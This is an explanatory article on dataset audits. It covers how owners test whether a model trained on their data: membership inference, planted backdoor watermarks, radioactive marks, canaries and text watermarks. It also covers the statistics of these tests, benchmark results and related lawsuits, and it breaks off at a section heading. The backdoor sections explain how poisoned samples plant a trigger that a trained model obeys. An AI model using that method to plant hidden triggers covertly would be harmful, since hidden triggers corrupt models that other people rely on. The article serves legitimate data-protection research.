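# What a Dataset Audit Should Achieve: Effectiveness, Fidelity, Robustness, Distinctiveness, Stealthiness and Efficiency, and How They Conflict

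## What is a dataset audit, and what should a good one achieve?

A dataset audit tests whether a particular machine-learning model was trained on a particular dataset. Companies that build models usually do not disclose their training data, and much of the data available to them is restricted by research-only licences, copyright or privacy law. Researchers have studied the problem under several names, including dataset ownership verification, dataset copyright auditing and data-use auditing.

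Suppose a university group photographs birds, labels 50,000 of the pictures by species, and puts them online under a licence that forbids commercial use. Two years later, a company starts selling a bird-identification service. A customer uploads a photograph and gets back the name of a species, perhaps with a confidence score. The group wonders whether the company trained the service on the group's pictures. It cannot see the company's files, code or model internals, but it can open an account, send photographs and read the answers.

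In this story the university group is the *owner* of the dataset, the company is the *trainer* (whether or not it used the group's pictures), and the classifier behind the service is the *suspect model*. An audit has to find something in the model's answers that would be there if the company used this dataset, and would be missing if it used a different dataset of the same kind. It is not enough for the service to name nearly all the birds in the owner's 50,000 photographs correctly, because a company that had hired its own photographers might do just as well.

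### The formal definition

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DATABench*, a benchmark of attacks on audits, define an audit as a function $A$ with three inputs and a yes-or-no output:

$$A(D, M, I) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the trainer used } D \text{ to train } M \\ 0 & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $M$ is the suspect model and $I$ is auxiliary information, which is anything else the owner needs. This might be a second set of bird pictures for comparison, or a record of which photographs the owner altered before release and how. If the alterations depend on a secret random choice, that choice is the owner's *key*.

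*SoK*, a survey with experiments by Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024), writes nearly the same function as $g(x, f(x)) \rightarrow 0 \text{ or } 1$, where $x$ is the dataset and $f$ is the suspect model. This version uses only the model's answers to the owner's data, $f(x)$, which are all the bird photographers can see of the model.

Both definitions leave open how much of a dataset a trainer must use before it counts. Shao and colleagues want an audit to return 1 even if the trainer used the dataset only "partly". Du and colleagues separate audits of single samples, of everything one person contributed, and of whole datasets, and they suggest that an owner could set a threshold in advance, such as 80%, and claim infringement of the dataset only above it. For a company that took 500 of the 50,000 bird pictures, the two rules give opposite answers. EVOX Productions, an American firm that photographs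 cars, alleges that 225 of the 8,144 images in a public research collection called Stanford Cars are its own, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Hugging Face open-source AI platform dragged into AI Copyright Wars* (2026). If so, a model trained on that collection has learned from EVOX's work, but only from a small part of the firm's archive. When $D$ holds a single sample, the problem becomes the older one of *membership inference*, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given sample was in its training set.

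The function defines the right answer, but a real audit cannot look that answer up. Instead, it computes a number from the model's behaviour and compares it with a threshold, so it will sometimes be wrong.

### Three stages, with the owner absent from the middle one

Shao and colleagues split the process into preparation, exploitation and auditing. In the preparation stage, the owner collects and labels the data, and may then apply a processing function $P$ that turns the raw dataset $D$ into the version for release, $\hat{D} = P(D, I)$. The function may leave the data unchanged, or it may add a *mark* (often called a watermark), a change that makes models trained on the data recognisable later. The *marking rate* is the share of samples that carry the mark. The owner can also hold some data back, which several kinds of audit require. The owner must do all of this before release, because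 nobody can add a mark to copies already downloaded.

Somebody else then trains a model. The owner does not know the architecture, the training method or what other data was used, and cannot interfere with the training. The trainer may routinely crop, blur and recolour the images, or may deliberately try to destroy evidence that the dataset was used.

A data broker may also stand between the contributors and the company that trains the model. *Unshaken by Weak Embedding* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2026), which introduces a marking method called DIP, starts from a broker who buys data from many contributors, resells it to model companies, and hides some of the sales to avoid paying the contributors. Here the company that trained the model paid for its data in good faith. An audit that returns 1 correctly reports that the model was trained on the contributor's data,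 but it does not identify the broker as the one who cheated.

In the auditing stage, the owner tests a model it already suspects. The method does not cover how to identify suspect models. Shao and colleagues suggest only that a close match between a model's task and the dataset is a reason to investigate.

### What the owner changes, what it sees, and where the evidence comes from

An audit is *intrusive* if the owner alters the data before release and *non-intrusive* if the owner releases it unchanged ($\hat{D} = D$). An archive whose pictures have been on the web for ten years can only use a non-intrusive audit for those copies.

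An audit is *black-box* if it needs only the model's outputs for chosen inputs, for example through a paid service, and *white-box* if it also needs the model's parameters or intermediate calculations. Some black-box services return a confidence score for every class, while others return only a label, which gives the owner much less information.

Shao and colleagues also distinguish between *internal* and *external features*. Internal features are those the model must learn to do its task, such as the shape of a beak or the colour of a wing for a bird classifier. External features are in the data only because the owner put them there. The distinction matters most when a trainer wants to hide its use of the dataset. The trainer can remove an external feature without harming the model, if it can find it. It can't remove the internal features, because the model needs them, so it can only try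 to weaken the link between the model and these particular pictures. The drawback of internal features for the owner is that they also appear in other people's photographs of the same birds.

In its copyright claim against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, Getty Images set one of its photographs beside a generated image bearing a distorted version of the Getty watermark, as Knowing Machines' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* recounts. The watermark served as a useful external feature, although Getty had not designed it for that purpose. Most dataset owners have no logo stamped across their data, so they must either plant a subtler mark or use features the data already has.

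### The families of methods

Membership inference on each sample is the simplest way to audit without changing anything. Models tend to fit their training samples more closely than new ones, so their answers tend to be more confident on the training samples. The owner sends the model each picture in the dataset, turns the answer into a score for how likely it is that the picture was in the training set, and averages the scores. To learn what scores are typical, the owner can train "shadow" models on similar data, knowing which samples each one was trained on.

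*Dataset inference* pools evidence from the whole dataset, since the evidence from any one sample is too weak to be conclusive. The usual measure is a picture's distance from the model's decision boundary, the point at which a small change to the picture would change the model's answer. If these distances are reliably greater for the owner's pictures than for comparable pictures that the model cannot have seen, the owner concludes that the trainer used the dataset. Models that do not sort inputs into classes have no such boundary. For these models, *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that compares the distribution of the model's internal representations of training data with that of fresh data.

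With a *backdoor watermark*, the owner marks some of the data so that a model trained on it tends to misclassify images carrying the same mark. For example, the owner pastes a small white square into the corner of a few hundred photographs and labels them all "magpie". A model trained on the data learns to associate the square with that label. To audit a suspect model, the owner pastes the square onto new pictures of herons and counts how many the model labels "magpie". A *clean-label* mark gets a similar result while leaving every label correct, which makes it harder to spot. Other versions don't use a single target label. Some only make the model's answers unpredictable when the square appears. DIP spreads the marked samples over several labels in fixed proportions, say 60, 20 and 20 per cent, then checks whether the suspect model's answers show the same split.

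*Radioactive marks* are named after the tracers that doctors use to follow a substance through the body. An image classifier first converts a picture into a long list of numbers, called its features, and uses them to choose a label. The dataset's owner changes the pixels very slightly, so that the features shift in a direction only the owner knows, without changing the labels. Training on these pictures shifts the model slightly in that direction, which the owner tests for statistically.

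Unlike backdoors, domain watermarks reveal that a model was trained on a dataset through its correct answers. The owner creates pictures in an odd style that ordinary classifiers get wrong, then adds normal-looking, correctly labelled samples to the dataset that teach a model to get those pictures right. If a suspect model classifies the odd pictures correctly, it was probably trained on the dataset.

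In a *twin-sample audit*, the owner makes two slightly different versions of each chosen picture, tosses a coin to decide which to publish, and keeps the other secret. Later the owner tests whether the model treats the published versions more like training data than their hidden twins. A model trained on neither should not systematically favour the published versions. This design cuts across the categories because the owner alters the data but plants no odd behaviour, and the evidence is still how closely the model fits the data. *VICTOR* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an audit for video classifiers, uses a related design. The owner publishes modified clips and keeps the originals hidden, choosing clips for which the modification normally changes a model's output substantially. If the suspect model responds to a published clip and its hidden original in nearly the same way, it has probably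 trained on the published one.

Text requires other methods, such as FunctionMarker, which adds invented function names and made-up definitions to the data. A language model trained on the text will give the owner's definition when asked about the function, and it is very unlikely to have learned that definition elsewhere. A simpler method is to insert a *canary*, a random string included only so that the owner can test for it later. The owner compares the probability the model assigns to the canary with the probabilities it assigns to other random strings that were drawn in the same way but never published.

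### From a number to a verdict

Nearly all of these methods end in a hypothesis test, and the twin-sample design is the easiest example. Suppose the bird photographers published one twin from each of 20 pairs. The audit tries to reject the *null hypothesis* that the company did not use their data. If that hypothesis is true, the published twin in each pair is as likely as the hidden one to get the higher confidence, because a coin flip decided which one to publish.

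The owner sends all 40 pictures and finds that the published twin scores higher in 15 of the 20 pairs. Twenty fair coins can fall in 1,048,576 ways, and 21,700 of those show at least 15 heads, so chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided about 2.1% of the time. That figure is the *p-value*. People often mistake it for the probability that the company is innocent, which also depends on how plausible the accusation was before the test. An owner who tests every bird classifier on the market should expect some low p-values from companies that did nothing wrong.

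To get a verdict, the owner has to choose a threshold before looking at the results. If the owner accuses a company whenever its model favours the published twin in at least 15 pairs, 2.1% of companies that never used the data will be accused. This is the *false positive rate*. If a model that did train on the pictures favours the published twin 80% of the time, it will reach the threshold with a probability of about 80%, the *true positive rate*. Raising the threshold to 16 lowers the false positive rate to 0.6%, but it also lowers the true positive rate to 63%. With the same evidence, the owner can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. More evidence reduces both. With 100 pairs and a threshold of 65, the audit would wrongly accuse about 0.2% of innocent companies and catch more than 99.9% of those that used the data.

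The calculation is this simple because the owner tossed the coins and so knows exactly how a model that wasn't trained on the dataset would behave. An owner who changed nothing before release has to estimate that behavior from other models or other data, and any error in the estimate makes the p-value wrong too.

### Who has to believe it

The acceptable false positive rate depends on what the owner wants to do with the result. Suing requires a much lower rate than sending a polite letter, because the other side will have its own experts and a strong incentive to look for an innocent explanation.

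EVOX is now in court over this. The firm says it has photographed nearly every car model sold in the United States since 2000 (EVOX Productions (2026), a complaint against the image-generation company Midjourney). In a separate suit against Stability AI, Runway AI, DeviantArt and Hugging Face, it claims that about 104,000 of its pictures were in LAION, the image collections used to train Stable Diffusion. LAION was public, so EVOX does not need a statistical test to argue that its photographs were included. On 12 October 2026, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss the claims. A hearing is set for 11 January 2027, and the court had not ruled as of mid-October (PayAuthors, *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*, 2026). All three argue that the training was fair use and that the claims come too late, and Runway and DeviantArt add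 that they did not train the model. An audit can help establish whether the model learned from the data, but it cannot resolve any of these arguments. It matters most when there is no public list of the training data.

When there is no public list, a court can force the trainer to open its files. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge in California approved a protocol for the suit that Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios brought against Midjourney. The company must copy all the image and video data behind versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and behind its video model, into storage that the studios' lawyers control. A named person must also declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). This is far better evidence than queries could give, but the studios could afford a lawsuit and got the evidence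 more than a year into it. The bird photographers would have only what they could learn from outside the company when deciding whether to sue, and an audit is probably most useful at that point. It would have to be good enough that a lawyer would rely on it and a judge would not reject it after the company's experts had examined it.

### Six objectives

Shao and colleagues name six things that a workable audit needs. They state them in words, as a summary of what designers should aim for, and then put two of them, robustness and distinctiveness, under attack in their own experiments. In the notation of their definition the six come out roughly like this:

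| Objective | What it asks | Formal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The audit detects that the trainer used the dataset | $A(D, M, I) = 1$ when $M$ comes from training on $\hat{D}$ |
| Fidelity | The published data stay as useful as the raw data | Models trained on $\hat{D}$ and on $D$ perform almost equally well at the dataset's own task |
| Robustness | Attacks do not change the verdict much | $A(D, \tilde{M}, I) = 1$ even when the trainer has built $\tilde{M}$ to evade the audit, at little cost to its usefulness |
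| Distinctiveness | The audit does not report an unused dataset as used | $A(D', M, I) = 0$ for any dataset $D'$ that played no part in training $M$ |
| Stealthiness | People cannot easily perceive the changes | Each published sample $\hat{x}$ looks like its original $x$ |
| Efficiency | The audit adds little work | The extra time for preparing the data and testing the model is small |

Effectiveness is a test's true positive rate, and distinctiveness is one minus its false positive rate. Either figure means little without the other, because an audit could be perfectly effective by returning 1 for every model or perfectly distinctive by always returning 0. It is therefore sensible to report both rates together for the first bird test, which detects 80% of real use at a false positive rate of 2.1%.

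Fidelity and stealthiness compare two versions of the dataset and do not involve the suspect model. A non-intrusive audit meets both automatically because there is only one version. Robustness is effectiveness against a trainer who is trying to avoid detection. Distinctiveness can also be attacked. A dishonest "owner" might construct a dataset after the fact so that an unrelated model seems to have trained on it, which Shao and colleagues call a forgery attack.

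The phrases "almost equally well" and "at little cost" are imprecise without numbers. In their experiments, Shao and colleagues treat an attack as failed if the model's test accuracy drops by more than 10%. Definitions of stealthiness also differ. Shao and colleagues require changes that are hard to perceive, while Du and colleagues require marked samples that the trainer cannot easily detect and filter out before training. A mark could meet the first requirement and fail the second, since software can detect patterns that people don't see.

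Other researchers list fewer goals, chosen to suit the problem they are working on. Yuan and colleagues set four for VICTOR: to modify only a small part of the dataset, and do so efficiently; to identify misuse reliably across different model architectures and ways of preparing the video; to introduce no harmful backdoor; and to withstand attacks that adapt to the method. They do not list avoiding false accusations as a separate goal, although the paper discusses it as a design challenge. The backdoor goal covers a risk that fidelity misses if fidelity means accuracy on ordinary inputs. A bird classifier with a backdoor triggered by a white square can score normally on ordinary photographs, yet anyone who finds out about the trigger can add the square to a photograph and make the classifier label it a magpie.

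Wang and colleagues set four requirements for DIP: a marking rate of at most 1%, robustness, no loss of performance on the main task, and few false positives. They cap the rate at 1% because the broker in their scenario might notice a larger share of odd samples, whereas a contributor can pass off a handful as noise. Unlike the other three requirements, a low marking rate matters only for its effects. Fewer altered samples are easier to hide and do less damage to the data, but they also leave a weaker signal in the trained model.

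Wang and colleagues also consider it desirable, though not required, that a method work for tasks other than classification. Most existing methods do not. Du and colleagues tabulated 27 papers and found that almost all dealt with images and most aimed at classifiers. *Dataset Copyright Auditing for Large Models* (Du, Su and Yu, 2025) found that auditing research on large language models and image generators has focused more on fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a finished model, than on pre-training. EVOX's complaint about LAION concerns the huge collections used in pre-training.

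## How well does an audit detect that a dataset was used?

The effectiveness of an audit is its true positive rate at a false positive rate fixed in advance. Researchers often report accuracy instead, the share of all verdicts that are right, which can make a poor audit look good. Suppose ten of the 200 bird classifiers on the market used the photographers' data. Audit A flags all ten, along with 10% of the others. Audit B flags nine of the ten and no others. Both audits score 95% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of models that did and didn't use the data. But on the real market, 19 of Audit A's 29 flags are wrong, while all nine of Audit B's are right.

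Dataset audits took this standard from work on membership inference, where Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that averages can be badly misleading. They trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and tested a simple attack on it. The attack guesses that a picture was in the training set if the model's loss on it is low. (Loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and it is low when the model is confident and right.) The guesses were right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the attack is most confident. That is slightly worse than chance. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified no training pictures, and it was good only at recognising pictures that the model had not trained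 on.

The area under the curve (AUC), a popular alternative to accuracy, averages the true positive rate over every possible false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Carlini and colleagues object that more than half of the score comes from false positive rates above 50%, where no attack is useful. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

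### Four measures in use

Papers on dataset audits rarely follow that advice exactly. They report at least four different numbers, and an audit can score high on one and low on another.

The *watermark success rate*, used for backdoor watermarks, is the share of marked test pictures to which the model gives the response the owner planted, such as the label "magpie" for herons with a white square. It measures how well the model learned the mark, but not how a model that wasn't trained on the dataset would respond. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *Radioactive data* when they blended a pattern of random noise into some training images of one class without changing any labels. In about 90% of cases, the trained model was more confident in that class when an image carried the pattern. But any other random noise had the same effect, so the response could not show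 whose mark the model had learned.

A p-value takes the innocent model into account, but it describes only one test of one model. It shrinks as the owner sends more queries, so a smaller p-value in one paper than in another may only reflect a larger number of queries. To measure how often an audit succeeds, researchers have to train many models and audit each one.

The *per-sample true positive rate* is how often a single picture is enough to tell a model that trained on the marked data from one that didn't, at a fixed false positive rate. The *verification success rate* is the share of repeated trials in which the whole audit gives the right yes-or-no answer. The second measure is closest to what an owner wants to know, but the number of trials and the kinds of model they included still matter.

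### The paired test for a backdoor watermark

*Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (2020) described a simple test for a planted backdoor, which Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, developed into a method called DVBW. It needs a model that returns confidence scores. For the bird photographers, it would go like this:

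1. Choose 100 pictures of birds that are not magpies, and make a copy of each with the white square added.
2. Send all 200 pictures to the suspect model and record its confidence in "magpie" each time.
3. For each pair, subtract the confidence without the square from the confidence with it.
4. Test whether the average difference is larger than a margin $\tau$, which Li and colleagues set at 0.2.

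Pairing matters because some birds look more like magpies than others. A black-and-white woodpecker might get a magpie confidence of 0.3 without the square, and subtracting removes that baseline from the comparison. The margin is needed because a white square may slightly change any model's answers. Without it, an owner who sent enough pictures could get a significant result from a tiny, meaningless difference.

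The test is a one-sided paired t-test. If $\bar d$ is the average difference, $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $m$ is the number of pairs, the statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d - \tau}{s / \sqrt{m}}$$

If the square raises the confidence in "magpie" by 0.65 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30, then $t = (0.65 - 0.2)/0.03 = 15$ and the p-value is practically zero. If the average rise is 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.05, then $t = -38$ and the p-value is practically 1. Innocent models get p-values of 1 in the paper's results because of the 0.2 margin. Without a margin, an innocent model's p-value could fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

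Li and colleagues marked 10% of CIFAR-10 and of a 200-class part of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. For models trained on the marked data, the average difference was between 0.72 and 0.99, with p-values from $10^{-23}$ down to $10^{-181}$. The difference was close to zero and the p-value was 1 in both kinds of control, which were models trained on unmarked data and marked models tested with the wrong pattern. The method also worked on film reviews and encyclopedia entries, where the pattern was an added word or sentence.

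The model need not learn the backdoor perfectly. By a theorem in the paper, if the model's confidence in the target label stays below 5% on unmarked pictures, a watermark success rate of about a third is enough for 100 pairs to give a p-value under 0.05. The p-values in the experiments are far smaller than the test needs, but they show only that this particular model responds consistently to the pattern. Concluding that it trained on the owner's data also relies on other models not responding that way.

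If the service returns only labels, the owner cannot measure a rise in confidence. Li and colleagues instead apply the Wilcoxon test to the labels the model gives to marked pictures. The test detected use in every image experiment, but with p-values as high as 0.018 on ImageNet. Its result also depends on how the classes are numbered, which has nothing to do with whether a company used the dataset. Li and colleagues therefore advise choosing a target label near the middle of the list, and warn that detection may otherwise fail if the watermark success rate isn't high enough. Counting how often the model gives the target label would avoid this problem.

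### The test for radioactive marks

The radioactive-data test inspects the model's weights. If the classifier describes each picture by $d$ features, its final layer has a weight vector $w$ of $d$ numbers for each class. It scores a picture for that class by multiplying each feature by the matching weight and adding the products. During training, the weight vector for "heron" moves towards the features of the heron pictures.

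The owner picks the secret direction $u$ at random for each class. A model trained on pictures shifted along $u$ should end up with a $w$ that leans a little towards $u$. The test measures this with the cosine of the angle between them,

$$c(u, w) = \frac{u \cdot w}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

If the model was not trained on the marked pictures, then $u$ is a random direction unrelated to $w$, and the distribution of the cosine between them is known exactly. Its mean is 0, because $u$ is as likely to point away from $w$ as towards it. Its variance is $1/d$, because the squared cosines between a vector and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1 and, by symmetry, each has the same average. The standard deviation is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 512$, that is about 0.044, so a cosine of 0.2 is about 4.5 standard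 deviations above the mean. A random direction would have a cosine at least that large only two or three times in a million. Even this slight alignment is strong evidence that the model was trained on the marked pictures, because in 512 dimensions nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to $w$.

The owner then combines the classes with Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of their p-values:

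$$Z = -2 \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_i$$

For a model that was not trained on the dataset, $Z$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. If ten species each have an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, $Z$ is about 46 and the combined p-value is about 0.0008.

A company that trains its own model from scratch gets its own set of features, so the 40th number in its list won't mean the same as the 40th in the owner's. The owner therefore runs unmarked pictures through both models, fits a linear map from one set of features to the other, and compares the translated weights with $u$. The p-value is still valid because $u$ is still random and independent of everything else in the calculation.

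Sablayrolles and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. When they marked 1% of the images and trained a new model from scratch, they got a p-value of about $10^{-4}$. Marking 2% gave about $10^{-13}$. The 1% result came from training on randomly cropped images, as is common. Training only on the centre of each image gave a p-value of about 0.22, which is no evidence that marked data was used. They guess that random crops vary the training images while still pushing the model in the direction of the mark. Two models trained without marked data gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.51, as expected by chance.

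The bird photographers can't see the company's weights, but they can compare the model's loss on marked and unmarked pictures. According to Sablayrolles and colleagues, this comparison detects use only when about 20% of the data is marked. A better way is to train a copy to imitate the service's answers (distillation) and test the copy's weights. The p-value was then about 0.03 with 1% of the data marked and below $10^{-3}$ with 2%. This method requires the service to return its full confidence scores and answer enough queries to train the copy.

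### Ten methods under the same conditions

These papers use different datasets, models and measures, so their results are hard to compare. In *DWBench*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 marking methods, ten for image classifiers and 15 for image generators, in a common setup. They limited how much each method could distort the images and varied the marking rate. They also examined attacks on the marks and datasets with several marks or owners.

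The table gives their main results for classifiers, using CIFAR-10 and a standard network called ResNet-18. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, as many as the bird archive, so the four marking rates correspond to 5,000, 500, 50 and 5 marked pictures. The first number in each cell is the per-sample true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate, so a value near 5% is no better than chance. The second is the verification success rate.

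| Method | Kind of mark | 10% marked | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVBW | Backdoor, blended pattern | 92.7% / 1.0 | 92.4% / 1.0 | 92.5% / 1.0 | 89.4% / 1.0 |
| DYTMark | Clean-label backdoor | 100% / 1.0 | 91.7% / 1.0 | 86.7% / 1.0 | 60.4% / 1.0 |
| SleepAgent | Clean-label backdoor | 26.7% / 1.0 | 68.6% / 1.0 | 15.3% / 1.0 | 15.6% / 0.6 |
| WANet | Backdoor, warped image | 99.5% / 1.0 | 89.7% / 1.0 | 14.7% / 0 | 4.4% / 0 |
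| UBWP | Backdoor without a fixed target label | 93.9% / 1.0 | 91.9% / 1.0 | 7.1% / 0 | 5.3% / 0 |
| RadioActive | Radioactive mark | 100% / 1.0 | 23.3% / 1.0 | 10.3% / 0 | 4.7% / 0 |
| DataIsotope | Added feature tied to a class | 58.0% / 1.0 | 9.3% / 1.0 | 5.1% / 0 | 5.7% / 0 |
| AntiNeuron | Shifted colours | 8.2% / 1.0 | 9.1% / 1.0 | 9.9% / 0 | 10.0% / 0 |
| ImgDup | Twin samples | 6.3% / 1.0 | 8.1% / 1.0 | 4.0% / 0 | 20.0% / 0 |
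| LBConsist | Clean-label backdoor | 71.7% / 1.0 | 13.4% / 0.2 | 8.3% / 0 | 6.3% / 0 |

At a marking rate of 10%, every method succeeds, though some lower the model's accuracy by eight or nine points. Seven of the ten stop working as the rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, although one of these, LBConsist, already succeeds only one time in five at 1%. The other three are all backdoors, and two of them still work with five marked images out of 50,000. Ren and colleagues attribute the strength of backdoors to the link they create between a pattern and a label, which is the kind of link a classifier is trained to learn.

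Each verification success rate comes from only five runs, so the figures are less certain than they look. A method that detects 80% of real use would succeed in all five runs about a third of the time, and even one that detects 55% would do so one time in 20. An audit that detects nothing is still right about a model that never saw the data, so a score of zero implies that all five runs used models trained on marked data. The figures are therefore true positive rates. The false positive rate differs between methods because each verdict follows the rules of the method's original paper.

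The results also get worse on other models and datasets. With a vision transformer, a newer type of network, five of the ten methods failed on CIFAR-10 at a marking rate of 1%. The number of settings with no successful audit rose from 49 on CIFAR-10 to 57 on TinyImageNet, which has many more classes.

### How weak signals add up to a verdict

In the table, ImgDup, the twin-sample audit from the previous section, has a per-sample true positive rate of 6.27% at a false positive rate of 5% when 10% of the data is marked. A single picture therefore provides almost no evidence, but the audit as a whole was right in all five runs.

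The number of pictures explains this. At that rate the owner has published about 5,000 twins. If the company never trained on them, about 250 should pass a threshold that 5% of pictures pass by chance, with a standard deviation of about 15. If 6.27% pass, that makes about 314, which is four standard deviations above the expected count. With 50 published twins, the same advantage raises the average number over the threshold from 2.5 to 3.1, which is too small a difference to detect. ImgDup's own test is more refined than this count, but it faces the same limit. Ren and colleagues also estimated the per-sample rates from at most 150 pictures per model, so 6.27% is a rough figure, and the 20% at the lowest marking rate is probably noise.

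An attack that fails the standard of Carlini and colleagues on single samples can still support a reliable verdict on a dataset, as long as the owner has enough samples and knows how a model not trained on the dataset would score on them. Backdoor audits need far fewer samples. DVBW can work with very few because one picture is usually enough to distinguish a model trained on the dataset from one that wasn't.

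A strong per-sample signal doesn't guarantee a verdict either. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 833 pictures of Pokémon, a method called Siren reached a per-sample rate of 68.7% with 2% of the pictures marked, but still failed in every run. The nine other methods that give a yes-or-no answer also failed at 2%, while five of the ten succeeded at 10%. A success rate of zero can mean that the evidence is absent or that the method's rule for a verdict is too strict for the evidence.

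### Getting by with fewer marked samples

Low marking rates matter most to people who own only part of a training set. DIP, the method of Wang and colleagues, is for contributors who can mark at most 1% of what they sell. It spreads the marked samples over several labels in fixed proportions, so the owner can run two tests on the model's answers to marked pictures. A *label test* checks whether the answers are the chosen labels, using the Wilcoxon test as DVBW does. A *proportion test* checks whether the labels appear in the planted ratio more closely than chance would explain. The owner accuses the company if the smaller of the two p-values is below 0.05.

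DIP also sorts the data into clusters of similar samples and marks the sample closest to the centre of each cluster, so that the marked set resembles the whole dataset. When Wang and colleagues marked random samples instead, the models reproduced the planted proportions less accurately.

With 1% of the data marked, the average watermark success rate was 89.4%. On CIFAR-10, DIP could detect use from labels alone with 0.4% of the data marked, or 200 pictures. The five competing methods, including DVBW, did not reach a p-value of 0.05 from labels alone at any marking rate up to 1%. When the model returned confidence scores, most of them did about as well as DIP. This difference helps explain why DVBW worked at far lower marking rates in DWBench, where it could use confidence scores.

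Some of DIP's advantage probably comes from the weakness of the label test. In one set of trials with 1% of the pictures marked, models gave DVBW's target label to at least 93% of the marked test pictures, but the label test's result was still not significant. A classifier that wasn't trained on the marked data would hardly ever give so many pictures of other things the same wrong label, so simply counting them would have been enough to detect the mark. The label test also failed when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 with DIP. The planted words appeared in 79% to 97% of the outputs, yet the label test's p-value was 1.0 in nearly every case, and only the proportion test detected the mark.

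Taking the smaller of two p-values gives an innocent company two chances to be wrongly flagged, which can raise the false positive rate from 5% to nearly 10%. Wang and colleagues found no false positives among the unmarked models they tried, and an owner could correct for the increase by halving the threshold. DIP can also fail to detect real use. When the mark was a subtle warping that differed from picture to picture, the label-only version failed to detect use of CIFAR-10 even with 1% of the pictures marked (p = 0.27).

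### Language models: how much text, and how often?

For text, detection depends on both the marking rate and how many times the model trains on each document. Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*. In their method, the owner rewrites each document with a language model that has a secret bias. At every step, the key and the two preceding tokens (words or pieces of words) determine how the vocabulary is split into two halves, and the rewriting model favours one of them. A model trained on the rewritten text learns a weak form of the same preference.

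To test whether a suspect model was trained on the marked text, the owner feeds it the text and checks how often its top guess for the next token falls in the favoured half. The owner then repeats the calculation with a million random keys that nobody used. If the real key has the 12th highest score out of a million, the p-value is 0.000012. The method assumes only that the real key is no different from the others if the model wasn't trained on the marked text, so it needs no formula for how such a model behaves.

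The researchers took 1,500 documents about invented people and events, so that no model could have learned about them elsewhere, and divided them into 2, 4, 8 or 16 groups, each with its own key. They mixed the documents into 131 million tokens of other text and fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, on each document between one and 16 times. The text under any one key made up between 0.05% and 6.3% of the total. Detection was poor after one exposure. With 16 groups, the AUC was 0.57, barely above chance. After eight exposures, it was at least 0.9999 regardless of the number of groups.

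Four of the settings gave the model almost the same amount of text under one key, about 0.55 million tokens or 0.4% of the total, and differed only in how that text was made up:

| Documents under one key | Times the model saw each | AUC | Typical p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 375 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| about 188 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| about 94 | 8 | 0.9999 | 0.000002 |

A few documents seen often left a much clearer trace than many documents seen once. (The AUC in the top row comes from only two marked and two unmarked models.) An audit is therefore less likely to detect the use of text that appears once in a large collection, particularly if the trainer removes duplicates. The third row also shows the problem Carlini and colleagues warned about. Its AUC is high, at 0.92, but a typical owner in that position would have a p-value of 0.07, which is too high to support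 a claim.

In larger runs on about 10 billion tokens, the marked text made up between 0.005% and 0.08% of the total. The mark was undetectable after a single exposure. After eight or 16 exposures, it showed clearly in models trained from scratch and less clearly in models that continued training from the finished Qwen3. One of the two keys in these runs also tended to score high on models that had never seen it, which could lead to false accusations.

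Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared their method with others that need no marks and rely only on how well the model predicts the text. Most of these did better, with a near-perfect AUC in almost every setting, including after a single exposure in the large runs. But the experiment gave them ideal conditions. To set a threshold, an owner needs unpublished documents of the same kind, and the strongest of these methods also require training several similar models. Most need the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to the text, which many commercial services don't provide. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method can work without any of these, although it still needs the token the model predicts next at every position in the owner's documents.

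## How likely is an audit to accuse a model that never saw the data?

An audit is distinctive if it rarely accuses a model that trained on something else. In practice the owner needs an upper limit on the false positive rate, for example that the audit will accuse an innocent company at most 5% of the time. But "5% of the time" is ambiguous until someone says what changes from one time to the next. For the bird photographers there are three candidates:

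| What varies | What stays fixed | What the false positive rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| The training of the model | The photographs | How often the audit accuses if the company trains again and again without them |
| The dataset | The model | How often the audit reports other archives that the company never used |
| The owner's random choices | The photographs and the model | How often the audit would accuse this model if the owner's coins had landed differently |

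The company would probably insist on the rate over retrained models, since its defence is that it built the classifier without these pictures. Shao and colleagues' definition of distinctiveness is closest to the rate over datasets. But the rate over the owner's random choices is the only one the owner can work out without knowing anything about the company.

### Why the owner cannot measure the rate over retrained models

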